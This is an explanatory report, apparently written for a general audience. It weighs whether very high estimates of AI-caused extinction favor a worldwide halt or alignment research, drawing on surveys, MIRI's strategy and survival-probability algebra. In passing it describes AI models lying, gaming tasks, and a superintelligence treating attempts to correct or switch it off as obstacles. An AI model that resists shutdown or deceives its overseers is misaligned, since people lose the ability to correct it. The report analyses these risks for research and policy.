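# Do Very High Estimates of AI Catastrophe Favor Halting Development over Alignment Research?

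## What do "very high estimate", "halt" and "alignment research" mean here?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Many AI developers also want to build a superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built one. Some researchers, including several at those companies, fear that a superintelligence could kill everyone, and a smaller group thinks that one built with present methods almost certainly would. Many in the smaller group have concluded that only stopping development would help. Others who share the fear work instead on the technical problem of preventing that.

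Alignment is the technical problem of getting an AI system to reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, including when it is more capable than they are. Most of the difficulty comes from that last condition, since people can check and correct a less capable system. A modern model's behavior also comes from an automated training process that sets hundreds of billions to trillions of numbers, called weights, and not from code that engineers write line by line. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) explain in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that, as a result, nobody can say with certainty why a model made a particular choice or how it would act in situations unlike its training. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose staff are among the most pessimistic people in the field.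 As evidence, they cite failures in current models. Users can still craft inputs that get around a developer's prohibitions, and models sometimes score well on a task in a way nobody intended, or lie to their users, despite developers' efforts to prevent it.

The argument that misbehavior could lead to catastrophe also depends on capability. People can switch off a weak system that pursues the wrong goal, but on this view a system far more capable than they are could permanently disempower humanity. It might then cause human extinction deliberately, for instance to stop people from building a rival AI, or as a side effect of pursuing goals that don't include human survival. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, objects that nobody can prove or disprove such a prediction.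 Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor who also holds a doctorate in microbiology, doubts the bioweapon scenario because assembling a pathogen depends on sequence, temperature and order, and one misplaced piece makes the whole thing fail.

### What a catastrophe estimate assumes

A catastrophe estimate is a person's probability that AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity. People in the field often call it p(doom). It is a judgment, not a measured frequency. In this report, a very high estimate is 90% or more.

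Much confusion comes from leaving out what the number assumes. A conditional estimate assumes something, most often that somebody builds superintelligence and no halt comes first. An all-things-considered estimate assumes nothing, so it already contains a guess about whether a halt will happen and how well it would work:

overall risk = (chance of no halt × risk without a halt) + (chance of a halt × risk with a halt)

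Suppose someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 95% without a halt and 25% with one, because halts can leak or end too early. If she thinks a halt is 50% likely, her overall estimate is 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 25%, or 60%. She could honestly give either 95% or 60% as her estimate. A second person could also hold 95% and 60% while thinking a halt is only 40% likely, if he thinks it would cut the risk to 7.5%. The two would quote identical numbers but disagree about how likely a halt is and how much it would reduce the risk.

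If the first person loses hope in politics and gives a halt a 2% chance, her overall estimate rises to about 94%, though she has learned nothing new about AI. So an overall estimate of 90% or more reflects pessimism about the chance of a halt as well as about alignment. Someone who thinks a halt would reduce the risk to 25% cannot consistently hold an overall estimate of 90% and give that halt more than about a 13% chance. The case for halting therefore depends on the conditional estimate rather than the overall one.

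The best-known very high estimate is conditional. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and they limit the claim to superintelligence built with anything like current techniques and understanding. Yudkowsky refuses to give a moderate percentage instead, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Soares went a little further by dropping the condition, telling Scripps News that he thinks the death of everyone on the planet is "the most likely outcome". Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk lower, at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026).

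Press reports often drop or add conditions. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%. The body of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives that time frame, but the summary at the top has "this decade", which leaves about four years. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, added "without proper safeguards", which makes the estimate conditional. A reader who compares Hubinger with Williams from headlines alone is probably comparing estimates of different things.

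### How far apart the published estimates are

The largest regular poll comes from AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that in the October 2023 round, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. AI Impacts asked respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, will exist at some point, and then to divide 100% among long-run outcomes from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Because this assumption covers HLMI built after a fifty-year halt as well as HLMI built in a race, the 38% figure does not measure risk without a halt.

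AI Impacts also asked each of several groups of respondents one of three more direct questions about extinction. It ran a new round in December 2024 but didn't publish it until September 2026. The figures below for that round come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The last rows come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which polls AI experts alongside "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. Its medians appear in Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article.

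| Who answered, and when | Event | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, October 2023 | Extremely bad long-run impact, assuming HLMI exists at some point | 5% | 9% |
| AI researchers, October 2023 | Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI researchers, October 2023 | The same, caused by human inability to control advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |
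| AI researchers, October 2023 | The same, caused by AI advances within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 10% | 18.3% |
| AI experts, spring 2026 | AI kills at least 10% of humanity by 2100 | 5% | – |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | AI kills at least 10% of humanity by 2100 | 2.4% | – |

In the 2023 survey, respondents asked about extinction through loss of control gave higher probabilities than those asked about extinction from AI advances in general. This is inconsistent, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction and so cannot be more probable. Different people answered each version, which could explain the gap, but the more likely explanation is that naming a mechanism makes a disaster easier to picture. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* warns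 that framing effects like this make any single figure less reliable. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* goes further and objects to asking about extinction in this way at all.

Between 2023 and 2024, the median answer to the general question doubled, while the mean rose by about two points. People tend to answer in round figures, so a modest shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%. The mean is the better guide to how much opinion moved. In 2024, with the three direct questions pooled, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%. About 10% of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited replied. Portfolio adds that people at frontier companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds its names.

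Estimates depend on who answers as well as on how the question is worded. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the organizers adapted the general question and added the word "unimpeded", which makes the answer closer to a conditional estimate. The audience's mean estimate before the event was 50.5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap partly to that word and partly to the audience, which had chosen to come.

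Some surveys cover a different event. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* concerns deaths, so a permanent loss of human control that killed no one would not count. When the institute told forecasters to assume rapid AI progress, their probabilities roughly doubled. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks had more than a 10% chance of "catastrophic" results by 2030 under business as usual. "Catastrophic" there means something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so these probabilities are not comparable to extinction estimates.

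Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, considers the probability of AI catastrophe effectively zero, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99%, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Yoshua Bengio, another Turing Award winner, gave a 20% probability in 2023 that AI "turns out catastrophic". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance of something going badly wrong "on the scale of human civilization", which need not mean extinction, at 10–25%. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, said in September 2026 that 10% within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, but also that nobody knows how to estimate the probability.

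Insiders can sound gloomier. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about 50%, without giving a date, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at 10% or more. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, interviewed both as part of a set of interviews. It found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits that members of safety teams are overrepresented, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

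An estimate of 90% or more is therefore unusual even among people who work on AI risk. We can't tell from the big surveys how unusual it is to give an estimate that high for the case where no halt occurs, because AI Impacts did not ask researchers about that case.

### Halt, pause and slowdown

A halt is an enforced stop to developing more capable frontier AI until stated safety conditions are met, so it can last indefinitely if nobody meets them. A pause is the same kind of stop with a set or expected end date, which may arrive when alignment is no closer to being solved. A slowdown lets development continue at a deliberately reduced pace.

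MIRI's staff want a halt in the full sense. Scher and colleagues propose an international agreement that would keep existing AI applications in use and postpone superintelligence until adequate safeguards exist, "potentially decades" from now. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement asking for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely and strong public support. Amodei's September 2026 call for AI companies to slow their pace was much milder.

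Polls tend not to separate slowing development from halting it. In November 2026, Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored "slowing or stopping" frontier development. In 2023, AI Impacts asked what rate of global progress over five years would make respondents most optimistic, and offered five answers from "much faster" to "much slower", with no option to stop. The share choosing one of the slower rates was about 35% in 2023 and 34% in December 2024, but the share choosing "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%.

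### Alignment research

Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems aligned and on checking whether they are. It is narrower than AI safety research, which AI Impacts defines to also include policy research and, in a later version, work on bias. So some of the 72% of researchers in the December 2024 round who wanted more AI safety research may have been thinking of fairness or regulation.

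AI Impacts asked about alignment separately in 2023, summarizing the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Just over half of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. On the whole, they did not think it more valuable to work on today than those other problems. AI Impacts did not ask them to compare alignment research with a halt.

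### Two meanings of "favor"

Whether a very high estimate favors a halt depends on who is choosing. A government faces the policy question of which course states should adopt if they can get others to adopt it too. AI Impacts included that condition in its question about speed by telling respondents to assume that any change "affects all projects equally". A researcher or donor faces the effort question of where to put the next working year or million dollars. The answer depends on marginal value, meaning the gain in survival probability from a small additional effort, and one person's effort does not bring about a treaty.

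The invented person with the 95% conditional estimate could firmly support a halt as policy and still do more good by donating to alignment research. She supports a halt because it would cut the risk from 95% to 25%. Each percentage point that a campaign adds to the chance of a halt therefore lowers her overall risk by 0.70 of a point. Each point that alignment research takes off the no-halt risk lowers her overall risk by only half a point, since she thinks there is a 50% chance of a halt. (Research might also make a halt safer or shorter, which would increase its benefit.) Suppose a donation would either add a thousandth of a point to the chance of a halt or take two thousandths off the no-halt risk. Research would then lower her overall risk by 0.0010 of a point and the campaign by 0.0007, so she should fund research while voting for any politician who promises a treaty. If the donation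 would change both by the same amount, she should fund the campaign.

Her loss of hope in politics also strengthens the case for research, unless she believes that research cannot reduce the 95% risk, a belief that often explains why her estimate is so high. If the chance of a halt is 2%, cutting the no-halt risk by one percentage point lowers the overall risk by 0.98 points, while raising the chance of a halt by one point still lowers it by 0.70 points.

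## How does the argument for halting run?

Most people who go from a very high estimate to a halt do so in five steps:

1. AI systems more capable than people will arrive soon.
2. Researchers will not have solved alignment by then.
3. A system that capable would cause a catastrophe if nobody had aligned it.
4. An effective worldwide halt would stop anyone from building one.
5. So people who want to prevent the catastrophe should put their effort into a halt.

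Steps 1 to 3 give a very high conditional estimate, and step 4 offers a way to avoid the condition. Step 5 does not follow from these steps, because they bear on what governments should do, while step 5 is about where people should put their effort. To reach it, an advocate must also claim that an extra million dollars raises the chance of survival more if spent on a halt than on anything else. Advocates usually defend this claim by ruling out the alternatives.

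### Colbourn's argument

Greg Colbourn's 2023 forum post *Timelines are short, p(doom) is high* contains all five steps. Colbourn thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does nearly everything people can do, was at most five years away. He put the chance of catastrophe at about 90% if anyone built it.

His timeline extends a trend in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Training compute was growing by a factor of about 4.2 a year. Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same capability with less compute, added another factor of 2.5. Together they multiply "effective" compute by about 10.5 a year. Starting from 10^25 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2022, he got 10^28 by 2025 and 10^31 by 2028, and he thought AGI would probably appear somewhere in that range. The trend shows how much compute developers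 will have, but how much AGI requires is a separate guess and the source of most of the uncertainty. His five years end in October 2028.

To explain the risk, Colbourn listed four unsolved problems, any one of which could be fatal. Outer alignment means picking the right goal for an AI, and inner alignment means getting the AI to have that goal. The others are misuse by people and coordination among many agents. Moderate pessimism about each is enough to produce a very high estimate of catastrophe. If the four were independent and each had a 56% chance of a timely solution, the chance of solving all of them would be about 10%. The chance is higher if progress on one tends to come with progress on the others.

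Colbourn didn't do this calculation and is gloomier than it would suggest. He thinks safeguards against a superintelligence have to be perfect, and he attributes nearly all of his remaining 10% to exotic possibilities, such as the world being a simulation. He considers the objection that parents pass on their values imperfectly and humanity survives anyway, but replies that no generation has had the power over its parents that a superintelligence would have over people.

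He wants a worldwide halt with no end date. Development would restart slowly once nearly all experts agreed that it was safe or a global democratic vote approved it. He then dismisses the other options. A crash program to align superintelligence would mean solving a very hard problem to a deadline, with no known solution even in theory. A "pivotal act", in which one group uses a powerful AI to stop everyone else from building dangerous ones, would first require a partly aligned AI. Waiting for a smaller disaster to frighten governments into acting could fail because humanity might not recover from the first disaster.

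The post opens by claiming that people who argue against stopping either expect AGI to take a long time or think the risk is low. Evan Hubinger, who wrote the first reply as evhub, was a counterexample. He put his probability of doom at around 80% and took short timelines seriously, but considered global stops "basically unworkable". (His 2026 figure of more than 10% covers only the next decade, so the two estimates don't conflict.) He wanted governments to enforce "responsible scaling policies" instead. Under such a policy, a company has to stop scaling up if its model shows a dangerous capability, while competitors that still comply can continue. Colbourn calls responsible scaling "basically an oxymoron" when AGI is so close. He and Hubinger agree fairly closely about the danger but disagree about what governments can be made to do.

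### MIRI's change of strategy

MIRI reached the same conclusion after about twenty years of working on alignment. Yudkowsky and two co-founders founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky gave up that assumption, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. In December 2020 Soares wrote that MIRI's latest research push, begun in 2017, had "largely failed".

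In a January 2024 strategy update, MIRI said it would probably now put policy and communications ahead of research. It had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time. It thought most of the field was working on side issues or assuming away the central difficulties, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. Meanwhile, it had become more hopeful about governments. Yudkowsky's 2023 TIME article calling for a worldwide moratorium on large training runs was the magazine's most-read page for a week, and the majority leader opened a US Senate forum on AI by asking everyone present for their p(doom).

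MIRI had changed how it ranked two poor options. Until then, it had placed much more hope in alignment because an enforceable agreement seemed so obviously difficult. Stewart (2024), in *April 2024 Newsletter*, wrote that MIRI had become more hopeful about such agreements only "relatively speaking". By that December, MIRI (2024) described an extinction-level catastrophe as extremely likely unless governments suspended frontier AI research.

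MIRI's *The Problem* gives the fullest statement of the argument. In it, MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction at upward of 90% without an aggressive policy response soon. The reasoning behind steps 1 to 3 is roughly as follows. AI will not stall at human level, because computers are faster than brains and easy to enlarge. A system that is good at long, difficult tasks has to keep pursuing a goal despite obstacles, and people who try to correct it or switch it off are obstacles. Current training shapes how a system behaves without reliably giving it the goal its developers intended. Engineers normally fix such problems by trial and error, but a failure with a superintelligence might leave nobody alive to try again.

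In an October 2026 interview, Soares put the chance of human extinction within ten years above 50%, according to Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement*. That is compatible with MIRI's 90%, since the lower figure allows for a halt and for superintelligence arriving more than ten years from now.

In *The Problem*, MIRI also argues against simply spending more on alignment. It doubts that even a well-funded crash program would work, because the people in charge would have to tell sound proposals from unsound ones, and everyone submitting one would have strong incentives to oversell it, to themselves as well as to regulators. The program would need leaders willing to reject every proposal at first, and MIRI thinks too few people are capable of that. It can easily imagine the work taking several generations of researchers. Yudkowsky and Soares go further and think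 people should first find ways to make humans smarter, then leave alignment to the smarter humans.

If governments are not ready for a halt, MIRI asks them to build an "off switch". They would track the relevant hardware, confine advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites and settle in advance who can order a shutdown. MIRI hopes this will attract wider support than a ban, because it would also help with smaller AI accidents.

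MIRI did not give up alignment research altogether. In its January 2024 update, it said it would continue technical alignment research as part of its portfolio, though it was more pessimistic that such work would succeed unless policy provided more time. Its Agent Foundations team, which did theoretical alignment work, left at the end of June 2024 because, MIRI explained, Yudkowsky and Soares had come to doubt that this type of work would yield significant results in time. By December 2025, MIRI (2025) described what remained as "a small amount of in-house technical alignment research". Its median budget for 2026 was about $8 million, including $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research, but governance work accounts for much of the research spending. For example, the six papers listed in MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) all come from its Technical Governance Team, whose *MIRI TGT Blog*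 has recently covered subjects such as how to verify what computing power is used for.

In 2024 MIRI worried that donors who had funded alignment research might not fund advocacy for a halt. Its first fundraiser in six years raised $3.4 million against a target of $6 million. Then Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million and an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million, and MIRI's reserves roughly tripled, according to its *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026).

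Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research program, dissented from the change in a footnote to the January 2024 update. She accepted a short-term push on policy but thought research was MIRI's greater comparative advantage in the medium to long term. She wanted more research that would support regulation, such as working out which measurements a safety standard should use. Over the following one to three years, she expected more from persuading decision makers at AI companies and building a scientific consensus than from substantial regulation.

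People outside MIRI have also accepted step 2 but concluded that it calls for more alignment research rather than a halt. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 461* that researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, an alignment theory startup, founded a nonprofit called Sequent because "alignment is not on track". Sequent will concentrate on alignment approaches that get too little funding.

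### What a point of each is worth

The disagreement between MIRI and Sequent is easier to see with some algebra. Let h be the chance of a sufficient halt, meaning one strict enough and long enough to do its job. Let s be the chance that humanity survives if there is such a halt, and a the chance that it survives if there isn't. The overall chance of survival is

S = h·s + (1 − h)·a

This restates the earlier formula for overall risk in terms of survival. Each point of h raises the chance of survival by the difference between the two cases, (s − a), and each point of a raises it by the chance that no halt happens, (1 − h).

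The table applies this to two invented people. Both give a halt a 5% chance.

| | Pessimist | Optimist |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a sufficient halt (h) | 5% | 5% |
| Survival with a halt (s) | 60% | 95% |
| Survival without one (a) | 3% | 80% |
| Overall survival (S) | about 6% | about 81% |
| Gain from one more point of h | 0.57 points | 0.15 points |
| Gain from one more point of a | 0.95 points | 0.95 points |

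A point of h is worth almost four times as much to the pessimist as to the optimist. But a point of a is still worth about 1.7 points of h to her, so she should back the campaign for a halt only if the money that would buy one point of a could buy more than that many points of h. For the optimist, the threshold is 6.3 points. Pessimism therefore raises the relative value of halting, but the choice also depends on what a point of each costs.

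Nobody knows those costs, and the answer depends heavily on what one assumes about them. It seems too generous to assume that a point costs the same everywhere, since going from 3% to 4% raises the chance by a third, while going from 80% to 81% hardly changes it. If a given budget can instead raise the odds of either outcome by a tenth, the two options are nearly equal for the pessimist: campaigning for a halt adds 0.27 percentage points to the chance of survival, and alignment research adds 0.28. For the optimist, research adds about twenty times as much as campaigning.

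So the pessimist needs a further reason to choose, and MIRI's is the crash-program argument. Step 2 requires only that a is low. Step 5 also requires that a stay low however much anyone spends, which is a stronger claim. If MIRI is right that funders can't tell good alignment work from bad, raising a by a point is extremely expensive, and the pessimist should campaign for a halt. If Sequent has found good approaches that lack money, raising a by a point may be cheap, and the same pessimist should fund Sequent.

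The value of each kind of work also changes as the other succeeds. For the pessimist, a point of h overtakes a point of a once the chance of a halt passes 43%. (A point of s, which research can also raise, is worth h, or only 0.05 points when a halt is 5% likely.)

### Campaigning for something unlikely to happen

The 5% in the table would not surprise MIRI, which expects its own campaign to fail. *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us*, a forum post by someone who shares much of MIRI's worry, says this expectation makes the strategy absurd on the surface, but defends it as "the least-doomed strategy in their world model". MIRI had already given the same defense in January 2024, when it wrote that policy efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us" but that every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to succeed.

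The reply is sound when the task is to choose between plans. A sick person choosing between a treatment that works 5% of the time and one that works 3% of the time should take the first and should still expect to die. Someone deciding where to spend money is in a slightly different position, because the plan most likely to succeed may already have all the help it can use. For the pessimist in the table, the halt and the chance of surviving without one each account for about three of the six percentage points in her estimate of survival. She can learn little from this near tie about where more money would do the most good.

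MIRI's December 2024 update argued that few scientists were explaining the danger candidly to policymakers or the public and that MIRI was well placed to do so. Early work on a neglected cause usually achieves more per dollar. MIRI also argued in January 2024 that the groundwork could be useful later, since governments that refuse a halt today might want one after a serious AI disaster that fell short of extinction. Both points are reasons to think that the next dollar would achieve more and that h is therefore cheaper. They were stronger in 2024 than they are now that the heads of AI companies openly discuss slowing down, although a public that already takes the danger seriously may also be easier to persuade.

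A more serious difficulty is that a failed campaign could do harm. The formula holds a fixed as h rises, but a badly designed halt might leave people worse off than no halt. A commenter on the same forum post argues that someone could have a very high estimate and still think government involvement would make the outcome worse, while someone with a low estimate could favor strong intervention because it would reduce the risk further.

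In *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, an August 2026 discussion, antra, a contributor at Anima Labs, describes this as a bet. Antra's optimistic guess is a 50% chance of good regulation after an AI disaster and a 50% chance of bad regulation that permanently damages the prospects for alignment. Antra thinks one would have to be very pessimistic about the alternative to accept those odds, and the two invented people's estimates support this. If good regulation amounts to a sufficient halt, taking the bet raises the pessimist's chance of survival from 3% to at least 30%, even if bad regulation would make extinction certain. The optimist starts at 80%, so she should refuse unless her chance of survival under bad regulation would still be at least 65%.

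### Doubts about the pessimistic premises

All of this assumes the pessimist's 3%, which many people who have thought hard about AI risk don't accept. *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us* mentions Rohin Shah and Paul Christiano, long-standing alignment researchers whose estimates are much lower than those of MIRI's leaders. Its author sees such wide disagreement among well-informed people as a sign that the field doesn't yet understand the central issues. That is equal reason to doubt estimates of 90% and 5%.

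One comment there traces MIRI's confidence to specific claims about how any AGI must think. The commenter thinks many alignment researchers would have more than 80% confidence in some or most of these claims, while MIRI's leaders have 95% or more in all of them. This difference grows when the claims are combined. If five claims are independent, 95% confidence in each gives 77% confidence that all are true, while 80% in each gives 33%. The actual claims are probably linked, which would narrow the gap but not close it.

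Critics of step 2 have a more concrete argument. Early writers on alignment worried about how to specify all of humanity's values, but the same post argues that developers will instead build systems that follow instructions. People can correct such systems as they go and even ask them for help with aligning the next, slightly smarter system. Current language models also turned out to understand human values rather well. A critic in the comments replies that an AI able to give serious help with alignment would already match humanity as a creative thinker, and that whatever process made it so capable would probably make it more capable still. Both agree that a lot depends on speed, since people can correct a system as they go only if it improves gradually.

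How soon AGI arrives matters more to Colbourn's argument than to MIRI's. He thinks safety research needs time to catch up, so if AGI took thirty years instead of five, researchers might solve alignment without a halt. MIRI's own forecasts were not especially short. In a fall 2023 poll of most of its researchers, the average forecast was 14.6 years to AGI and the median was nine, with one person at 52. Even 52 years might not be enough if alignment takes several generations.

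Some of MIRI's pessimism is about how people will behave. *MIRI’s communications strategy, with the public and with us* reports that its leaders have said, in effect, that humanity could well fail even if alignment were fairly easy, because rival teams would cut corners. The post's author agrees and also worries that perfectly obedient AIs in the hands of rival governments or companies might fight their owners' wars. Better alignment techniques do little about that. On this view, *a* can stay low even after the technical problem is solved, which strengthens the case for a halt, or at least for some way of ending the race.

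People who agree on every fact about AI can still assign different values to *a*, because they count different futures as survival. Antra places a positive value on some futures in which people live on but permanently lose control, as long as life and a diversity of minds survive. Someone with that view has a higher *a* than Yudkowsky, and so has less to gain from a halt.

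## Does it matter why the estimate is high?

Two people who both put the risk of catastrophe at 90% without a halt can have reason to favor opposite strategies. Suppose survival requires that working alignment methods exist by the time somebody builds superintelligence, and that the builders use them. Nora thinks there is a 12.5% chance that the methods will exist in time, and an 80% chance that developers would then use them. Felix thinks there is an 80% chance that the methods will exist in time, but only a 12.5% chance that competing developers would use them. Both estimates give a 10% chance of survival.

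Research that makes working methods four percentage points more likely raises Nora's chance of survival by 3.2 points and Felix's by half a point. A law that makes developers four points more likely to use the methods raises Nora's chance by half a point and Felix's by 3.2. A halt would give researchers the time that Nora thinks they lack. It would protect Felix too, but perhaps only while it lasts, since developers who skip precautions now could easily skip them again after thirty years.

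### Five sources of a high estimate

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists several breakdowns of catastrophic AI risk, including one with four categories: malicious use, an AI race, organizational risks and rogue AIs. For the choice between a halt and research, it also matters whether people who fear rogue AIs think alignment is impossible or will just come too late. Splitting that category in two gives five sources of a very high estimate.

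| Why the estimate is high | What a halt does | What alignment research does | What else would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment is impossible, or nearly so | Works only if it is permanent | Little, unless it proves the impossibility | Keeping to weaker or specialized AI |
| Alignment is solvable, but there is too little time | Provides the missing time | Uses that time, and may shorten the work | A slowdown; more researchers |
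| Developers race and skip known precautions | Stops the race while it lasts | Helps if it makes precautions cheaper | Enforced safety rules; liability for damage |
| People misuse the systems | Keeps stronger systems from them, but not existing ones | Little, since an aligned system may also obey a malicious user | Access controls; defenses against pathogens and cyberattacks |
| Institutions fail in general | Little against harm from AI already in use | Little | Monitoring and stress tests |

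The case for combining a halt with research is strongest when the estimate is high because time is short, since a halt gains nothing if nobody works on alignment during it. But people mean different things when they say that time is short. Soares has written that he does not consider alignment extraordinarily hard technically. He sees it as a normal scientific problem that people have to master unusually early, and he lost hope because almost nobody was working on the hard parts. Yudkowsky doubts that even 30 to 50 years of hard work would be enough, because he thinks people can't tell real alignment work from bogus work. MIRI gives the same reason against a crash program. Moving good researchers onto the hard parts would therefore help much more if Soares is right than if Yudkowsky is.

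For someone like Felix, the most useful alignment research lowers the "safety tax", the performance a system loses when developers make it safe. A developer in a race is more likely to adopt a safety method that doesn't reduce performance. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) finds that some methods designed to keep AI systems from resisting shutdown have a high safety tax. Felix should prefer work on lowering the tax of these methods to work on inventing new ones.

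Fear of misuse can even become an argument for racing. In the comments on MIRI's January 2024 strategy update, a MIRI staff member replied to a suggestion that MIRI should talk about more than alignment. The staff member thought it very unlikely that anyone could control the first superintelligent systems, so warning governments about "rogue humans" would mislead them. A government that believes its enemies could control a superintelligence will probably believe that it could too, and will try to build one first.

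In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, compares institutional failure to a financial crisis. Over decades of deregulation, banks cut the cash they held in reserve. The system still absorbed shocks for a long time because a bank that ran short could borrow from others, so nothing prompted stricter rules until it was too late. Society could become fragile in the same way as AI spreads through the economy, the military and politics. Vredenburgh argues that this could happen even if AI never became much more capable, in which case halting frontier development would miss most of the problem. She points to the stress tests central banks now run, but says researchers still have to work out an equivalent for AI.

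One person can have several of these worries. Wei Dai, who has written about AI risk for many years, estimated about a 50% chance of doom from an alignment failure, and about a 50% chance of doom even if alignment succeeds. He counts losing most of the future's potential value as doom, even if people survive. His total is therefore about 75%, and solving alignment completely would lower it only to about 50%. He thought these figures were more than enough to justify something like a pause.

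### Is alignment impossible in principle?

Yampolskiy, the computer scientist who puts the risk at 99%, believes that "lower level intelligence cannot indefinitely control higher level intelligence". Arguments for impossibility often draw on results in computer science such as Rice's theorem, which shows that no procedure can decide for every possible program whether it behaves in some given way. The theorem doesn't settle whether advanced AI can be controlled, because developers only have to build one program that they can check. Engineers already prove that some small programs behave correctly, but nobody knows how to do that for a neural network with trillions of weights.

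A different argument is that risk adds up over time. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out in *AI Survival Stories* (2025) that most safeguards depend on something fallible, such as a human supervisor or an off switch. Each safeguard therefore leaves some risk, which humanity has to survive year after year. If the risk is 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving 3,000 years is about 5%.

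That result depends on the yearly risk staying roughly constant. If the risk started at 0.1% and fell by 1% of its value each year, the total risk would stay below 10% forever. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that it would fall so smoothly. They expect safety to fall behind whenever a new capability appears, and they think enough of these dangerous periods would eventually destroy humanity. Even if they are right, an argument about thousands of years gives little support to a 90% estimate for this century.

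Yampolskiy's claim is also about control, which people need only over a system that would otherwise harm them. Cappelen and colleagues note that people could survive an AI that is indifferent to them, even if it lacks good values. For example, it might leave Earth to explore space. But they doubt that AIs would stay indifferent, because AI companies gain nothing from a system that leaves and would go back to building ones they can use.

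Svarc (2025), in *Defending Alignment*, objects that Cappelen and colleagues have not shown why powerful AIs would come into destructive conflict with people. He argues that states have conflicting goals but do not inevitably destroy one another. In their reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues answer that states deter one another because their power is roughly comparable, while people might have no way to deter a vastly more powerful AI. They add that they never claimed to prove that alignment will fail, only that it is less likely to succeed than optimists think. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* goes further than Svarc on one point, suggesting that a clearer account of why AI systems might resist shutdown could undermine some traditional arguments for extinction risk.

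If alignment is impossible, a halt that lasts until researchers solve it will never end, and its advocates should ask for a permanent ban. In a 2023 post, Colbourn mentioned Yampolskiy's view that alignment is impossible, noted that it was far from a consensus and concluded that "we need more time", but more time helps only if Yampolskiy is wrong.

### Survival stories

Most arguments for a high estimate describe how AI could destroy humanity. Cappelen and colleagues instead list the ways humanity could survive, which they call survival stories, and ask how likely each one is to fail. They have four:

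- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals give it no reason to destroy humanity.
- **Oversight:** some powerful AIs do have such goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

They estimate the chance of catastrophe by multiplying four chances of failure, each calculated on the assumption that the earlier stories have failed. Their "alignment fan" gives the stories a 10%, 20%, 50% and 40% chance of success, so the estimate is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 21.6%. The table compares this with two of their other examples. Its last row leaves out the two plateaus, so it gives the conditional estimate for a world that builds extremely powerful AI.

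| Chance that the story succeeds if earlier ones fail | Pessimist | Alignment fan | Ban fan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 10% | 10% | 5% |
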